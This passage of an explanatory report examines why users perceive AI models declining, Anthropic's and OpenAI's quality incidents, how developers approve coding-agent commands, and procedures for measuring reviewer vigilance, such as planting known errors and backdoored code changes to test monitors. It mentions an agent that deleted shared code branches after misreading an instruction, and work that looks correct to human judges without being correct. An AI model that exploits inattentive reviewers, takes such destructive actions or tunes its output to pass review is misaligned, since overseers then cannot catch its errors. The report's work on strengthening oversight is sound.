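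Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline. Anthropic says the evaluations were noisy and that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. It had also not been running them continuously on the systems that served users. Even with continuous testing, the decline would have been hard to detect, because a fault in 0.8% of requests could lower a test score by at most 0.8 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop of that size in a model that scores 75%, Anthropic would need about 46,000 test answers from before the fault and as many from after it. A test for a specific symptom can need far fewer answers, since a single Thai word in an English answer is enough to raise suspicion. Anthropic has since added checks for unexpected characters.

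Privacy rules also limited which conversations Anthropic's engineers could read. The company opened an investigation only in late August. The first public confirmation covered one fault, which had degraded some answers from Claude Opus 4.1 for 56.5 hours, as Willison noted at the time. Anthropic's status page, *Model output quality* (2025), shows that the company had dealt with all three causes by 12 September. It published the full explanation on 17 September, six weeks after the first fault.

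The explanation doesn't show how many of the people who complained had received a faulty answer. In early August, more than 99% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the right servers, so some of the first complaints may have been right only by coincidence.

### Claude Code in spring 2026

Complaints about Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, began in early March 2026. Users said that it seemed less intelligent, forgot what it was doing, repeated itself and chose odd tools. Some also reached their usage limits faster than expected. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April, attributed the decline to three changes:

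| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default setting for how long the model thinks | 4 March | 7 April |
| Fault that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning after a session had been idle for an hour | 26 March | 10 April |
| Instruction to keep messages short | 16 April | 20 April |

Anthropic had announced the first change to users. They could undo it, but most kept the new default. The company did not publish what share of sessions each change affected. Direct access to the models through Anthropic's API, the interface that other programs use, did not change.

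Anthropic's staff were partly using a different version of Claude Code from the public one. The second fault got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of test and internal use, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. It had tested the instruction to be brief for several weeks without seeing a decline. It later ran a broader set of evaluations, and one of them showed a drop of 3%.

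Meanwhile, people outside the company had to guess at the cause. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) mentioned habituation as a possible explanation, since people might have been getting used to something that had once felt magical. The article appeared on 16 April, the day Anthropic introduced the third change. A week later, Willison (2026), who had been sceptical in 2023, wrote that the complaints were "grounded in real problems" in the software around the models. Rajesh Jethwa of the consultancy Digiterre told LeadDev that users had waited about seven weeks for the explanation.

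Users were right that Claude Code had got worse, but some of their evidence was weak. On 12 April, the makers of the BridgeBench test announced that Claude Opus 4.6's score had fallen from 83.3% to 68.3%, and called this proof of a decline. According to VentureBeat, the researcher Paul Calcraft found that the first result came from six tasks and the second from 30. On the six shared tasks, the score had fallen only from 87.6% to 85.4%. The announcement also came two days after Anthropic fixed the second fault and four days before it introduced the third change.

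Stella Laurenzo, a senior director at the chip company AMD, had stronger evidence. She analysed 6,852 Claude Code sessions and found signs that the model had been thinking less and stopping early more often since February. Anthropic replied that one of the changes she cited only hid the model's reasoning from users. The three confirmed changes can't explain a decline that began in February, but on 9 February Anthropic had also changed how the model decides how long to think. Her analysis may have picked up real changes as well as a change in what users could see.

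An evaluator who tested Opus 4.6 only through Claude Code in late March could have underestimated it, while one who used the API would have noticed nothing wrong.

### When repeated tests found no decline

In August 2024, people were complaining that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had got worse. Aider's *Sonnet seems as good as ever* (2024) compared every clean run of the same code-editing test since the model's launch. The scores typically varied by about 2% in either direction between identical runs and showed no noteworthy decline. In a statement quoted by Willison, Anthropic said it had changed neither the model nor the system running it. Aider had tested the model through the API, so its results don't cover changes to the Claude website. The same kind of test would also have missed all three changes to Claude Code in 2026.

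A later project, *We measured Opus 5.5 for 30 days. Here's what we found* (NinjaHawk, 2026), looked for smaller changes. NinjaHawk first ran 2,336 questions four times each on Claude Opus 5.5, which was always right or always wrong on about 97% of them. NinjaHawk then ran 78 questions with less predictable results every day, using fixed prompts and a fixed version of Claude Code. Accuracy was 58.4% in the first ten days, 59.2% in the next ten and 57.1% in the ten after that.

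The standard error of each change was 1.8 points, so the test has a good chance of detecting only drops of about 5 points or more. This is more sensitive than it sounds, because a 5-point drop on these 78 questions would lower the model's score on all 2,336 by less than 0.2 points if its other results stayed the same. But short questions won't reveal a fault that appears only in long coding sessions, and because the test uses a fixed version of Claude Code, it can't detect faults in later versions.

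When users complained in autumn 2025 that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had got worse, OpenAI searched widely for causes. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025), written for the Codex team, reports no single large fault that would explain a steady decline. The team did find slightly worse results on some older hardware, and a fault that made the model switch languages mid-sentence in less than 0.25% of sessions.

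It also found that people were connecting Codex to more tools, and that in a growing share of sessions the model replaced the conversation with a summary to free up space. The model's accuracy fell with each summary. The length of sessions, however, had stayed fairly steady in recent weeks. More complicated setups and more frequent summaries could therefore have caused part of the decline that users noticed, without any change in the model.

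The investigation still missed a fault. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, Fitch traced it to a version released on 1 October 2025, which removed settings that some programs need to find their software libraries. These programs kept running, but much more slowly; in one of Fitch's tests, a calculation took 2.7 seconds instead of 0.24. OpenAI accepted a fix on 9 January 2026, 100 days after the release, and thanked him in the release notes. The fault affected only certain computer setups, so it probably explains few of the autumn complaints, though users with those setups were right that performance had dropped.

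### Telling the causes apart

Three comparisons can separate most of the possible causes. The first is to rerun the same prompts on a fixed version of the model. The second is to save answers from the launch period and have the same people rate them again later. The third is a blind comparison, in which people see old and new answers to the same prompts without knowing which are which. Ideally, the results would be:

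| Cause | Score on the same prompts | New ratings of old answers | Blind comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model or serving got worse | Falls | Unchanged | Old answers preferred |
| Standards rose or novelty faded | Unchanged | Fall | No preference |
| Tasks got harder | Unchanged | Unchanged | No preference |
| Bad runs noticed and shared | Unchanged | Unchanged | No preference |

The last two causes give the same results. To tell them apart, researchers could take random samples of users' tasks from both periods and run them all on one version of the model. If the later tasks get lower scores, users have started giving the model harder tasks. A random sample also includes users who had no reason to complain.

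A rerun shows only whether something changed in the parts the test includes. If the named model, the settings and the surrounding software all stay fixed, a lower score points to the servers. Testers can then change one part at a time. OpenAI ran the same evaluations on every version of its Codex program from 0.40 onwards, and Anthropic removed lines from Claude Code's instructions one by one to see what each did. A side-by-side test also requires the old model to remain available. In 2023, OpenAI kept old versions for only a few months, so anyone who wanted to make a later comparison had to save the old model's answers.

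People may recognise an answer they have already rated, so it helps to mix old answers with new ones. If ratings of the old answers fall, the drop can help researchers estimate how much of a perceived change comes from the raters rather than the model. Blind raters may still guess the version from its style, as they easily could have with the June version of GPT-4, which gave four-character answers.

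Complaints are a useful warning because users try far more tasks and setups than a company's own tests cover. In both of Anthropic's cases, users noticed a problem before its evaluations detected it, and their specific examples helped the company locate the faults. OpenAI's Codex team made such reports more useful by linking each one to the hardware that had run the conversation.

The number of complaints is a poor measure of how much a model has declined, because it depends on how many people use the model, how far a post spreads and how easy the fault is to describe. A few Thai words in English answers may prompt more complaints than a small loss of accuracy across every answer, even if the loss of accuracy does more harm.

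## Claude Code: how reviewers approve an agent's actions

Developers who use Claude Code also oversee it, because it runs commands and edits files on their computers. A mistake can do damage that never shows up in the finished code. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists examples from inside the company, including an agent that misread an instruction and deleted branches of code from a shared server.

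Permission prompts exist to stop such mistakes. Claude Code pauses, shows the proposed command or change, and waits for the developer to approve or reject it. This was the default until August 2026, when Anthropic began replacing most prompts with an automated check. Reading and searching files didn't need approval, but much else did. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found that in a typical session the user gave about four instructions, each of which set off around ten actions.

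Developers who tire of the prompts can tell Claude Code not to ask again about a type of command, write a standing rule, or turn the prompts off. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions began with the prompts turned off. Many of the rules were very broad. For example, a rule that allows every Python command lets the agent run almost any program it writes.

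A developer who reads every prompt may still not learn what a command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 user reports of problems with agents and files. Automatic approval contributed to 80 of them and uninformative prompts to 31. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the script could contain any code.

### More automatic approval, more interruptions

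People check individual actions less as they gain experience. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published in February, people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of them. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. People with around ten sessions did so in 5% of turns, and experienced users in about 9%. (A turn is the work Claude does between one instruction and its next stop.)

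One reading is that people become complacent and stop checking because the agent has usually been right. Anthropic favours another, that they move from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when it goes wrong. A new user who reviews each action can reject a bad one, and so rarely needs to interrupt. Supervising by watching suits software because people can test the result and undo many changes.

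The reasons people interrupted only partly support the second reading. In 32% of cases, they wanted to supply missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. People also commonly interrupted because they had enough help already or wanted to take the next step themselves. They were evidently watching whether the work was going in the right direction, but this is weaker evidence that they would notice a harmful command. A deletion may also finish before anyone can interrupt it.

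Interruptions per turn can also rise while interruptions per action fall. Anthropic's later study rated people's knowledge of their task's subject and found that a novice's instruction led to about five actions and an expert's to about 12. If turns also grew from five actions to 12 as people got used to Claude Code, interrupting 5% of turns at first would mean one interruption per 100 actions, and interrupting 9% later would mean one per 133. This is only a possibility, because knowing a subject isn't the same as having experience with the tool, but Anthropic could check it with its own data.

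The people with 750 sessions are also unusually heavy users. The data cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by the time of publication had averaged about five a day. They may have preferred automatic approval from the start. Anthropic adds that they may bring harder tasks, which need more human input, and that some of the change may just be people adjusting a default they never liked.

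*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) tests more directly whether people replace approval with other checks. It surveyed 203 developers about how much independence they gave their agents, how often they approved actions without close review, and which safeguards they used. Developers who gave agents more independence tended to approve more actions without close review, and they were no more likely to use any of the safeguards. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

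The survey responses are self-reports from volunteers, and giving an agent internet access without close review may be harmless in an isolated test environment. Still, if experienced developers were mostly replacing one form of oversight with another, some sign of it should have appeared in the responses.

The agent's improvement is also a good reason to check less. Among Anthropic's staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. A falling rate of checks shows complacency only if it falls further than the risk does.

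### Why a 97% approval rate proves little

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented before starting work. It argued that such a high approval rate suggests many people approve prompts by reflex.

The figure fits that explanation, but it would also fit careful review. If one command in 100 were unsafe, a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of commands. Plans differ from commands because people reject them for reasons unrelated to safety. A plan describes in ordinary language what Claude will build, and users have opinions about that. In the study of sessions, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. The 39% does show that people are willing to say no to Claude when they have an opinion.

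To find out whether people read the prompts, someone has to show them a command that they ought to reject.

### One dangerous command

Anthropic had a research vendor do this with 1,053 paid professional testers. They worked on a coding study in a specially built environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a plainly dangerous command. Only the displayed text was different, so approving it did no harm.

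143 of the testers, or 13.6%, rejected the command. Testers who saw it early in a session rejected it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who had already seen 50 or more prompts.

With so many testers, chance could move the overall figure by only about two points either way. It is less certain how well the figure applies to developers at work. The testers had no code of their own to lose, and someone paid to finish a task in an artificial environment may reasonably assume that nothing in it can do damage. A developer might also notice an odd command more easily in a familiar project. On the other hand, people usually take more care when they know they are being evaluated, and these testers had been reviewing actions for hours at most, not months.

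People approve harmful actions in real work. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among those in which users approved actions by hand, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% of those that used the automated check. But users chose the method themselves, perhaps for different kinds of work, and flagged sessions aren't typical, so the comparison is weak evidence about which method is safer.

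The drop from 17% to 5% is harder to interpret than the overall figure, because Anthropic doesn't explain how the vendor decided when each tester would see the command. Suppose careful testers catch 20% of dangerous commands and hasty ones catch 5%, however long they have been working. If hasty testers get through more prompts before the command appears, they will make up most of the group with 50 or more prompts. That group will then have a lower catch rate even though nobody has become less careful. Assigning the position of the command at random would rule out this explanation. Anthropic also doesn't give the number of testers in each group, so readers can't calculate how uncertain the 5% is.

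Anthropic published the experiment to explain why it was making an automated check the default. The check lets Claude work for longer without a person, which benefits Anthropic commercially. That interest is a reason to want the missing details, though not to doubt the count of 143. The missing details include the commands themselves, which only Anthropic has described as "clearly dangerous". The experiment also had no group that knew to look out for danger, so it measures how people behave when they are busy with something else, not how well a careful reviewer would do. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

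### Tiredness within a session and familiarity over months

The experiment took place within single sessions, so it offers evidence about what happens to a reviewer over an hour or an afternoon, but not over months of use. The usage data cover months, but they record people's settings and interruptions, not whether anyone caught a dangerous command.

Even within a session, tiredness is only one possible cause of a decline. A tester who has seen 50 safe prompts has also learned that prompts in this environment are usually safe, so they have less reason to look closely, however alert they are. Someone who starts out treating every rate of dangerous commands as equally likely would put the chance that the next one is dangerous at 1 in 7 after five safe prompts and 1 in 52 after 50. Giving half of the testers a break after 50 prompts would help separate the two causes, because rest reduces tiredness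 without changing what they have learned.

The best evidence for the longer term comes from developers' own accounts. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners who use agents and surveyed another 115. About a third (33.6%) said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after seeing many similar requests.

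Salerno and colleagues think the true share is probably higher, since people may not notice or admit that they have become careless. In the same survey, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, yet only 13.6% of Anthropic's testers caught a plainly dangerous command. The comparison is loose because the people and settings were different, but it is a reason not to measure oversight by asking overseers how careful they are.

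Familiarity can also make quick approval safer. A developer who has seen the same test command 200 times doesn't need to read it again. In addition, 76.6% of those surveyed said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. To separate familiarity from tiredness, researchers could show new and long-standing users the same dangerous command as their first prompt of the day.

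### Complacency and rare targets

Psychologists studied both ways of missing a problem long before coding agents existed. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the experiments and concluded that complacency arises when people's other tasks compete with the automated one for attention. It affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice doesn't cure it. Permission prompts create the same competition, since they usually arrive while the developer is thinking about something else.

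People miss rare things even when looking for them is their only task, so complacency is not the only problem. In 2005, Wolfe and colleagues had people search cluttered images for particular objects. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

It also occurs in hospitals. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a breast-screening service's normal work over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later examined the same images in a session where half showed cancer, they missed 12%.

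One explanation is that people demand more evidence before they report something rare. Suppose that how suspicious an image looks to a person follows a bell curve, centred on 0 for harmless images and on 3 for targets, measured in standard deviations. A person who reports everything above 1.5 misses 7% of the targets and raises a false alarm on 7% of the harmless images. If the same person, with the same eyesight, raises the threshold to 2.5, false alarms fall to 0.6% but misses rise to 31%.

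*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that when targets were rare, people's threshold for reporting one rose a great deal, while their ability to tell targets from other things hardly changed. Small studies tended to find larger shifts, so the average may be exaggerated. The shift was also larger when people learned the right answer after every trial, probably because they kept seeing how rare the targets were. Developers seldom get such feedback on their approvals, so the effect may be weaker for them than in many laboratory studies.

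A higher threshold can explain why someone approves a doubtful command, but it is a poorer explanation for approving a plainly dangerous one, which should exceed any sensible threshold once the person has read it. Most of Anthropic's testers probably didn't read the dangerous command properly.

Other experiments also suggest that speed and inattention lead people to miss rare targets. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) found that people respond faster when targets are rare, and that they can correct many of their misses if given the chance, but a developer who has just approved a deletion may not be able to undo it. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026), an experiment with 60 people, found that misses came mainly when people's minds had wandered. This tendency to miss rare targets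 has proved hard to reduce, though planting known targets among the ordinary items may help (*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*).

People did much better in a study where the actions they should reject were common. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 34 people without a software background approve or deny each of 18 actions by a simulated assistant. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages, and participants blocked about 60% of them. Anthropic's testers may have done so much worse partly because such actions were rare. But Yan's participants also had nothing else to do, saw each action described in plain language, and made only 18 decisions, so the gap between 60% and 13.6% can't be attributed to rarity alone.

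### When skipping a check makes sense

If nearly every prompt is safe, reading them all might be a waste of time. Write p for the chance that a command is harmful, c for the chance that a check catches it, D for the damage it would do, and k for the cost of the check. Checking is worthwhile when

p × c × D > k.

Yan's participants took about eight seconds per decision. For a developer whose time costs $100 an hour, that is 22 cents. For p, a rough starting point is Anthropic's estimate that 0.8% of agents' actions through its API appear irreversible. If a tenth of those are mistakes, p is 0.0008, or one command in 1,250. A careful reader who catches 80% of them should check whenever the average damage is above

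$0.22 / (0.0008 × 0.8) ≈ $340.

At 50 prompts a day, this reader would spend about seven minutes on checks. But if one command in 100,000 is harmful, each harmful command has to do an average of $27,500 in damage before reading every prompt is worth the time. Nobody has published how often Claude Code's commands are harmful (p) or how much damage they do on average (D), so the objection could be right for a hobby project and wrong for a bank. The objection also explains the testers' behaviour rather well, since D was zero for them.

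The calculation depends just as much on c. A reviewer who catches only 5% of harmful commands, like the testers who had seen 50 or more prompts, needs an average damage of $5,500 to justify the same eight seconds. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) draws the conclusion that asking a tiring reviewer about everything can be less safe than asking about less. Suppose that a harmful command is equally likely to come anywhere in a run of 100 prompts, and that the reviewer catches 17% in the first half and 5% in the second, or 11% overall. A system that asked only about the 50 riskiest commands would do better if those included the harmful one at least 65% of the time. (This assumes that the extra prompts caused the decline in Anthropic's experiment, which is uncertain.)

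A sensible developer would therefore check selectively, approving routine commands at a glance and reading the ones that could do serious harm. Many of the people Salerno and colleagues surveyed said they do this. But the objection doesn't excuse approving a plainly dangerous command, which selective checking should catch. A developer who checks selectively still has to look at each prompt to see whether the command is routine.

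Wu and colleagues found that developers with more to lose from a mistake tended to check less, which gives little support to the idea that people skip checks mainly where a mistake would do little harm. The 65 developers who worked on systems where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm approved six of seven types of action without close review more often than other developers did. Likewise, 70% of developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The second difference remained after the researchers accounted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers of critical systems may have other protection, such as isolated test environments, which would make quick approval less risky.

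The value of p can also rise. Like reviewers who stop checking after early successes, a developer who no longer reads the prompts is unlikely to notice the change before something breaks. The damage may then fall on an employer or its customers, who had no say in whether the developer should spend eight seconds reading a prompt.

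## How oversight procedures can correct for exposure

An organisation that relies on human judgments of AI can measure how exposure has changed them, or arrange the work so that they change less. Researchers have tested few of the available procedures on people who oversee AI. Most come from fields that met the problem earlier:

| Procedure | Where it comes from | Tests with people judging AI |
|---|---|---|
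| Record each judge's exposure | Ordinary record-keeping | Researchers have compared users by experience, but not tested whether records improve decisions |
| Have fresh and experienced judges rate the same outputs | Online advertising | None in the studies described so far |
| Plant known errors | Airport security | Researchers have measured catch rates, but not whether regular planting raises them |
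| Randomise order, hide model names, repeat items | Psychology experiments | Common in research, untested as a routine for overseers |
| Brief people on a model's limits | Staff training | One experiment with members of the public found a small effect |
| Rotate reviewers | Airport security | None in the studies described so far |
| Hand checks to software | Aviation, medicine, software | Some data on errors caught, little on lost skill |

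### Recording what each judge has used

The easiest step is to record with every judgment how many hours the judge has used the model, on which tasks and in which versions. METR asked Anthropic for such details about its staff survey. In *Human review*, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, asks organisations to log their reviewers' decisions and each case in which a reviewer overrides an AI system. Adding the reviewer's exposure to that log would take little extra work.

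Without a record of each judge's experience, overseers can't tell whether an average rating changed just because the panel did. If new judges rate a model at 70 out of 100 and experienced ones at 60, raising the experienced share of the panel from half to four fifths lowers the average from 65 to 62.

However, splitting the results leaves fewer people in each group. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 15 points, the difference between the averages of eight new judges and eight experienced ones has a standard error of 7.5 points, so a real gap of 10 points could easily go unnoticed. If a gap does appear, either experience or self-selection could have caused it. Hours are also a crude measure of experience, since 200 hours of writing emails with a model teach someone little about its skill at finding security flaws.

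### Fresh and experienced judges on the same outputs

People who see many poor advertisements become less willing to click on any, so showing more of them may make money at first but lose it later. Google's advertising engineers needed to measure this effect of exposure, but over several months clicks also change with the season and with other updates to the system. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, found it basically impossible to remove those influences with a statistical model, so they changed the experiment.

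Researchers at Google kept one group of users on a new version of the search page for months. Every day they also drew a random group from a large pool of people who normally saw the old version, and showed them the new one for that day only. Both groups saw the same version that day, so any difference in how often they clicked came from what they had seen before. Partly because of these studies, Google cut the number of advertisements on its mobile pages by about half over two years.

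The same comparison would work for judges of a model. Suppose a group of judges rates a model's live outputs at 70 at launch and at 58 three months later. The organisation has stored a random sample of outputs from the launch. The experienced judges now rate these at 62, and fresh judges, who have never used the model, rate them at 70:

| | Outputs stored at launch | Current outputs |
|---|---|---|
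| Experienced judges | 62 | 58 |
| Fresh judges | 70 | 66, if the assumptions below hold |

Both groups rated the same outputs, so exposure accounts for the 8-point difference between them. The other 4 of the 12 points come from the model or from the tasks people now give it.

This split assumes that the two groups are alike apart from their exposure, which the organisation can arrange by choosing at random who starts at launch and who waits. If it uses volunteers instead, the judges who disliked the model most may have left, which would make exposure look less harmful to ratings than it was. *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments* discusses this survivorship bias in studies of websites. The split also assumes that the experienced judges don't remember the stored outputs, so it is better to show them outputs they haven't rated before.

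General standards could also have risen, because everyone has seen better models elsewhere since launch. Here they apparently haven't, since fresh judges give the launch outputs 70, as the first judges did at launch. If fresh judges had given them 66, then 4 of the 12 points would have come from the general rise in standards, 4 from exposure to this particular model and 4 from the model or its tasks.

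The last assumption is that exposure lowers ratings of old and new outputs equally. Fresh judges can test it by rating the current outputs as well. If they give them 70 instead of the predicted 66, they see no decline in the model, and the gap between the groups is 12 points on current outputs but only 8 on old ones. This could happen if, for example, experienced judges have learned to spot a fault that newcomers miss and that has become more common.

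That possibility also shows the method's main weakness, which is that it measures a difference between judges without showing who is right. Suppose the judges are estimating the percentage of outputs that are correct. If a careful check finds that 61% of the stored outputs are correct, experience has made the judges more accurate, and adding 8 points to their ratings would undo what they learned. If the check finds 71%, the correction is justified. An organisation therefore needs correct answers for at least a sample of the stored outputs.

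Fresh judges are also hard to find, because nobody stays fresh for long. With a popular chatbot, "fresh" may have to mean new to this version or this kind of task. With a standard deviation of 15 points, 30 judges in each group would give a margin of error of about 8 points, barely small enough to detect the difference in the example. Halving that margin would take 120 judges in each group.

Three months, about the usual length of Google's studies, may also be too short. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026) describes an experiment at the music service Pandora in which the effects of changing the amount of advertising could more than double between two months and a year. Hohnhold and colleagues also measured changes in groups of people, not individuals, so an average correction of 8 points could be quite wrong for any one judge.

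### Planting known errors

X-ray machines at many airports add pictures of weapons or bombs to the images of some passengers' bags. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005) explain in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* that a message tells screeners when they have caught a planted picture, missed one, or raised an alarm when no picture had been planted. The airport gets a catch rate for each screener, and the screeners get feedback that real bags almost never provide. The planted pictures also make threats appear more often, which should counteract the tendency to miss rare targets.

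Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million planted images that 728 screeners at a European airport saw over four years. About 3% of bags had one. When testers tried to smuggle real prohibited items through in their baggage, a screener whose catch rate on planted images was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of finding the item. But screeners caught a smaller share of the smuggled items (79%) than of the planted ones, so their catch rate on planted images overstated how well they found real items.

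AI companies could do the same with the people who review their agents. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from Apollo Research, propose planting flaws such as a code change with a hidden backdoor and counting how many get past both the automated monitors and the human reviewers. Apollo has tested monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI in this way. According to the report, nobody has run, or at least published, a comparable test of the human reviewers behind them. (Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers measured how users approve commands, not how the company's own reviewers handle flagged activity.)

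Testing those reviewers would probably require planting flaws directly in their queue. Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and people read about 50 of them. If the automated filters ranked a planted flaw as an average flag, it would have about a 1 in 2,000 chance of reaching a person. Planting flaws earlier in the process would therefore mostly test the filters, not the reviewers.

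The nearest published test of people checking an AI's judgments comes from education. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) had 12 experts check the scores an AI gave to teaching videos. The researchers planted 26 errors by moving a score at least two points on a five-point scale. The experts caught 44% of the errors and objected to 10% of the scores that were about right. They had instructions to verify the scores, and up to three of the ten scores for a video could be false. Someone approving an agent's commands sees errors far less often and usually has other work to do.

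A catch rate means little without the rate of false alarms, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every error. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, therefore recommend planting errors among items known to be sound and combining the two rates in a standard measure of how well someone tells them apart:

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate).

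Here z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, with 50% at zero. For the experts who checked the teaching videos, d′ is −0.15 − (−1.28) = 1.13. A group that caught 60% of the errors but objected to 19% of the sound scores would have the same d′. It would be more suspicious, but no better at telling good scores from bad ones. If an organisation's catch rate falls but d′ is unchanged, reviewers have become more willing to approve things, and a reminder or more frequent planted errors may help. If d′ has also fallen, reviewers have lost attention or skill.

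### How many planted errors are enough

Suppose a reviewer really catches 14% of dangerous commands, about the rate among Anthropic's testers. After n planted commands, the 95% margin of error on the measured rate is roughly

1.96 × √(0.14 × 0.86 / n).

With 50 planted commands, the margin of error is about 10 points either way, so the measured rate could easily be 5% or 23%. With 200 it is about 5 points, and with 1,000 about 2. Fifty are enough to show that someone misses most dangerous commands, but barely enough to show a change over time. If the true rate fell from 17% to 5%, 50 planted commands before the fall and 50 after would give a difference slightly less than twice its standard error.

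Comparing individual reviewers also takes many test items. Buser and colleagues found that each screener had to see about 100 planted images before 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners rather than luck. By the end of the four years, each screener had to see 189, because most were catching nearly everything and their scores were close together.

Collecting results on 50 planted errors would also take 25 weeks if 4% of the 50 transcripts that Anthropic's reviewers read each week were planted. That rate is the upper end of the usual range at airports. The results would describe the whole team, not any one reviewer, and the team's habits might change over those six months. A company could plant more errors, but its reviewers would then spend more time on fake problems. It also has to make sure that approving a planted command does no harm. Anthropic's vendor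 did this by changing only the text on the screen.

### When planted errors mislead

Planted errors may be easier to catch than real ones. In an earlier study at another airport, screeners thought about a third of the planted images looked unrealistic. The problem could be worse for AI. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that AI agents may make mistakes unlike those people make, and that training on human approval favours work that looks correct to human judges. Reviewers might then catch most of the errors a colleague plants but few of the model's own.

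It is also easy to forget some kinds of error when choosing which to plant. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI systems. Every system missed the same seven errors, all of them omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. A scheme for testing people who review agents should therefore include missing tests and unreported failures as well as bad commands. It could also reuse real errors that reviewers approved and someone later discovered, though it would still lack the kinds that nobody has discovered.

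Reviewers also get used to the planted items. At the airport, catch rates rose over the four years, and Buser and colleagues couldn't tell whether screeners had become better at finding threats or had learned to recognise the pictures. The airport replaced at least 10% of them each year. The researchers recommend replacing more, starting with the easiest, when the average catch rate approaches 90%.

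Telling reviewers the result of a test has its own risk. Screeners who meet threats only as planted pictures may assume a bag is safe once the machine shows that the suspicious object wasn't planted. That would be a dangerous lesson for someone overseeing an AI agent, and it is a good reason to keep some tests that look like real incidents until they are over, as the smuggling tests do. People who suspect a test also tend to behave differently, so Pistillo and colleagues expect reviewers to catch a larger share of planted flaws than of real ones.

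### Random order, hidden names and repeated items

Presenting answers in random order corrects the average of many judgments more reliably than it corrects any one person's. In the earlier example with five right and five wrong answers, the judge who always moved a fifth of the way toward each new result ended at 30% or 75%, depending on which came first. If many such judges see the ten answers in random orders, their average is about 52%, close to the true 50%. Each judge may still be far off, so an organisation with a single evaluator gains little from random ordering. It could at least have that evaluator write down a judgment after each item and then compute the tally separately.

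Random order is also impossible for much real oversight. For example, an agent's second command depends on its first, so a reviewer who saw them shuffled would not understand either. Random order works for evaluators who rate independent answers, and for red-teamers if they can start with different parts of a model.

When the aim is to compare models, it is best to hide their names, which removes another influence on judgment. In experiments by Logg and colleagues, people gave identical advice 50% more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm. A judge who knows that an output comes from the newest model may likewise look for improvement. Showing the name is better when the aim is to prevent harm, because an overseer sometimes needs it. For example, if last week's version tended to delete files, a reviewer should know which version proposed this week's deletion.

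An organisation can track changes in a judge's standards by reusing the same reference items instead of finding new ones. Each month, the judge rates the same 20 outputs, mixed in with new work. If the average rating of these outputs falls from 70 to 64, the judge has become about 6 points stricter, and the organisation can allow for that when it interprets the new ratings. If the judge's rating of any one item varies randomly from month to month with a standard deviation of 10 points, the measured change has a standard error of about 3 points, so 20 items are enough to detect a shift of 6 points but not one of 2.

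The judge may remember the items and repeat old ratings to be consistent, even though their standards have changed. Replacing a few items each month makes this harder, but the judge must rate the old and new items together at least once so that the two sets can be linked. As with fresh judges, a shift in the ratings doesn't show whether the judge has become better or worse, but including reference items with known correct answers would.

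### Briefing people on a model's limits

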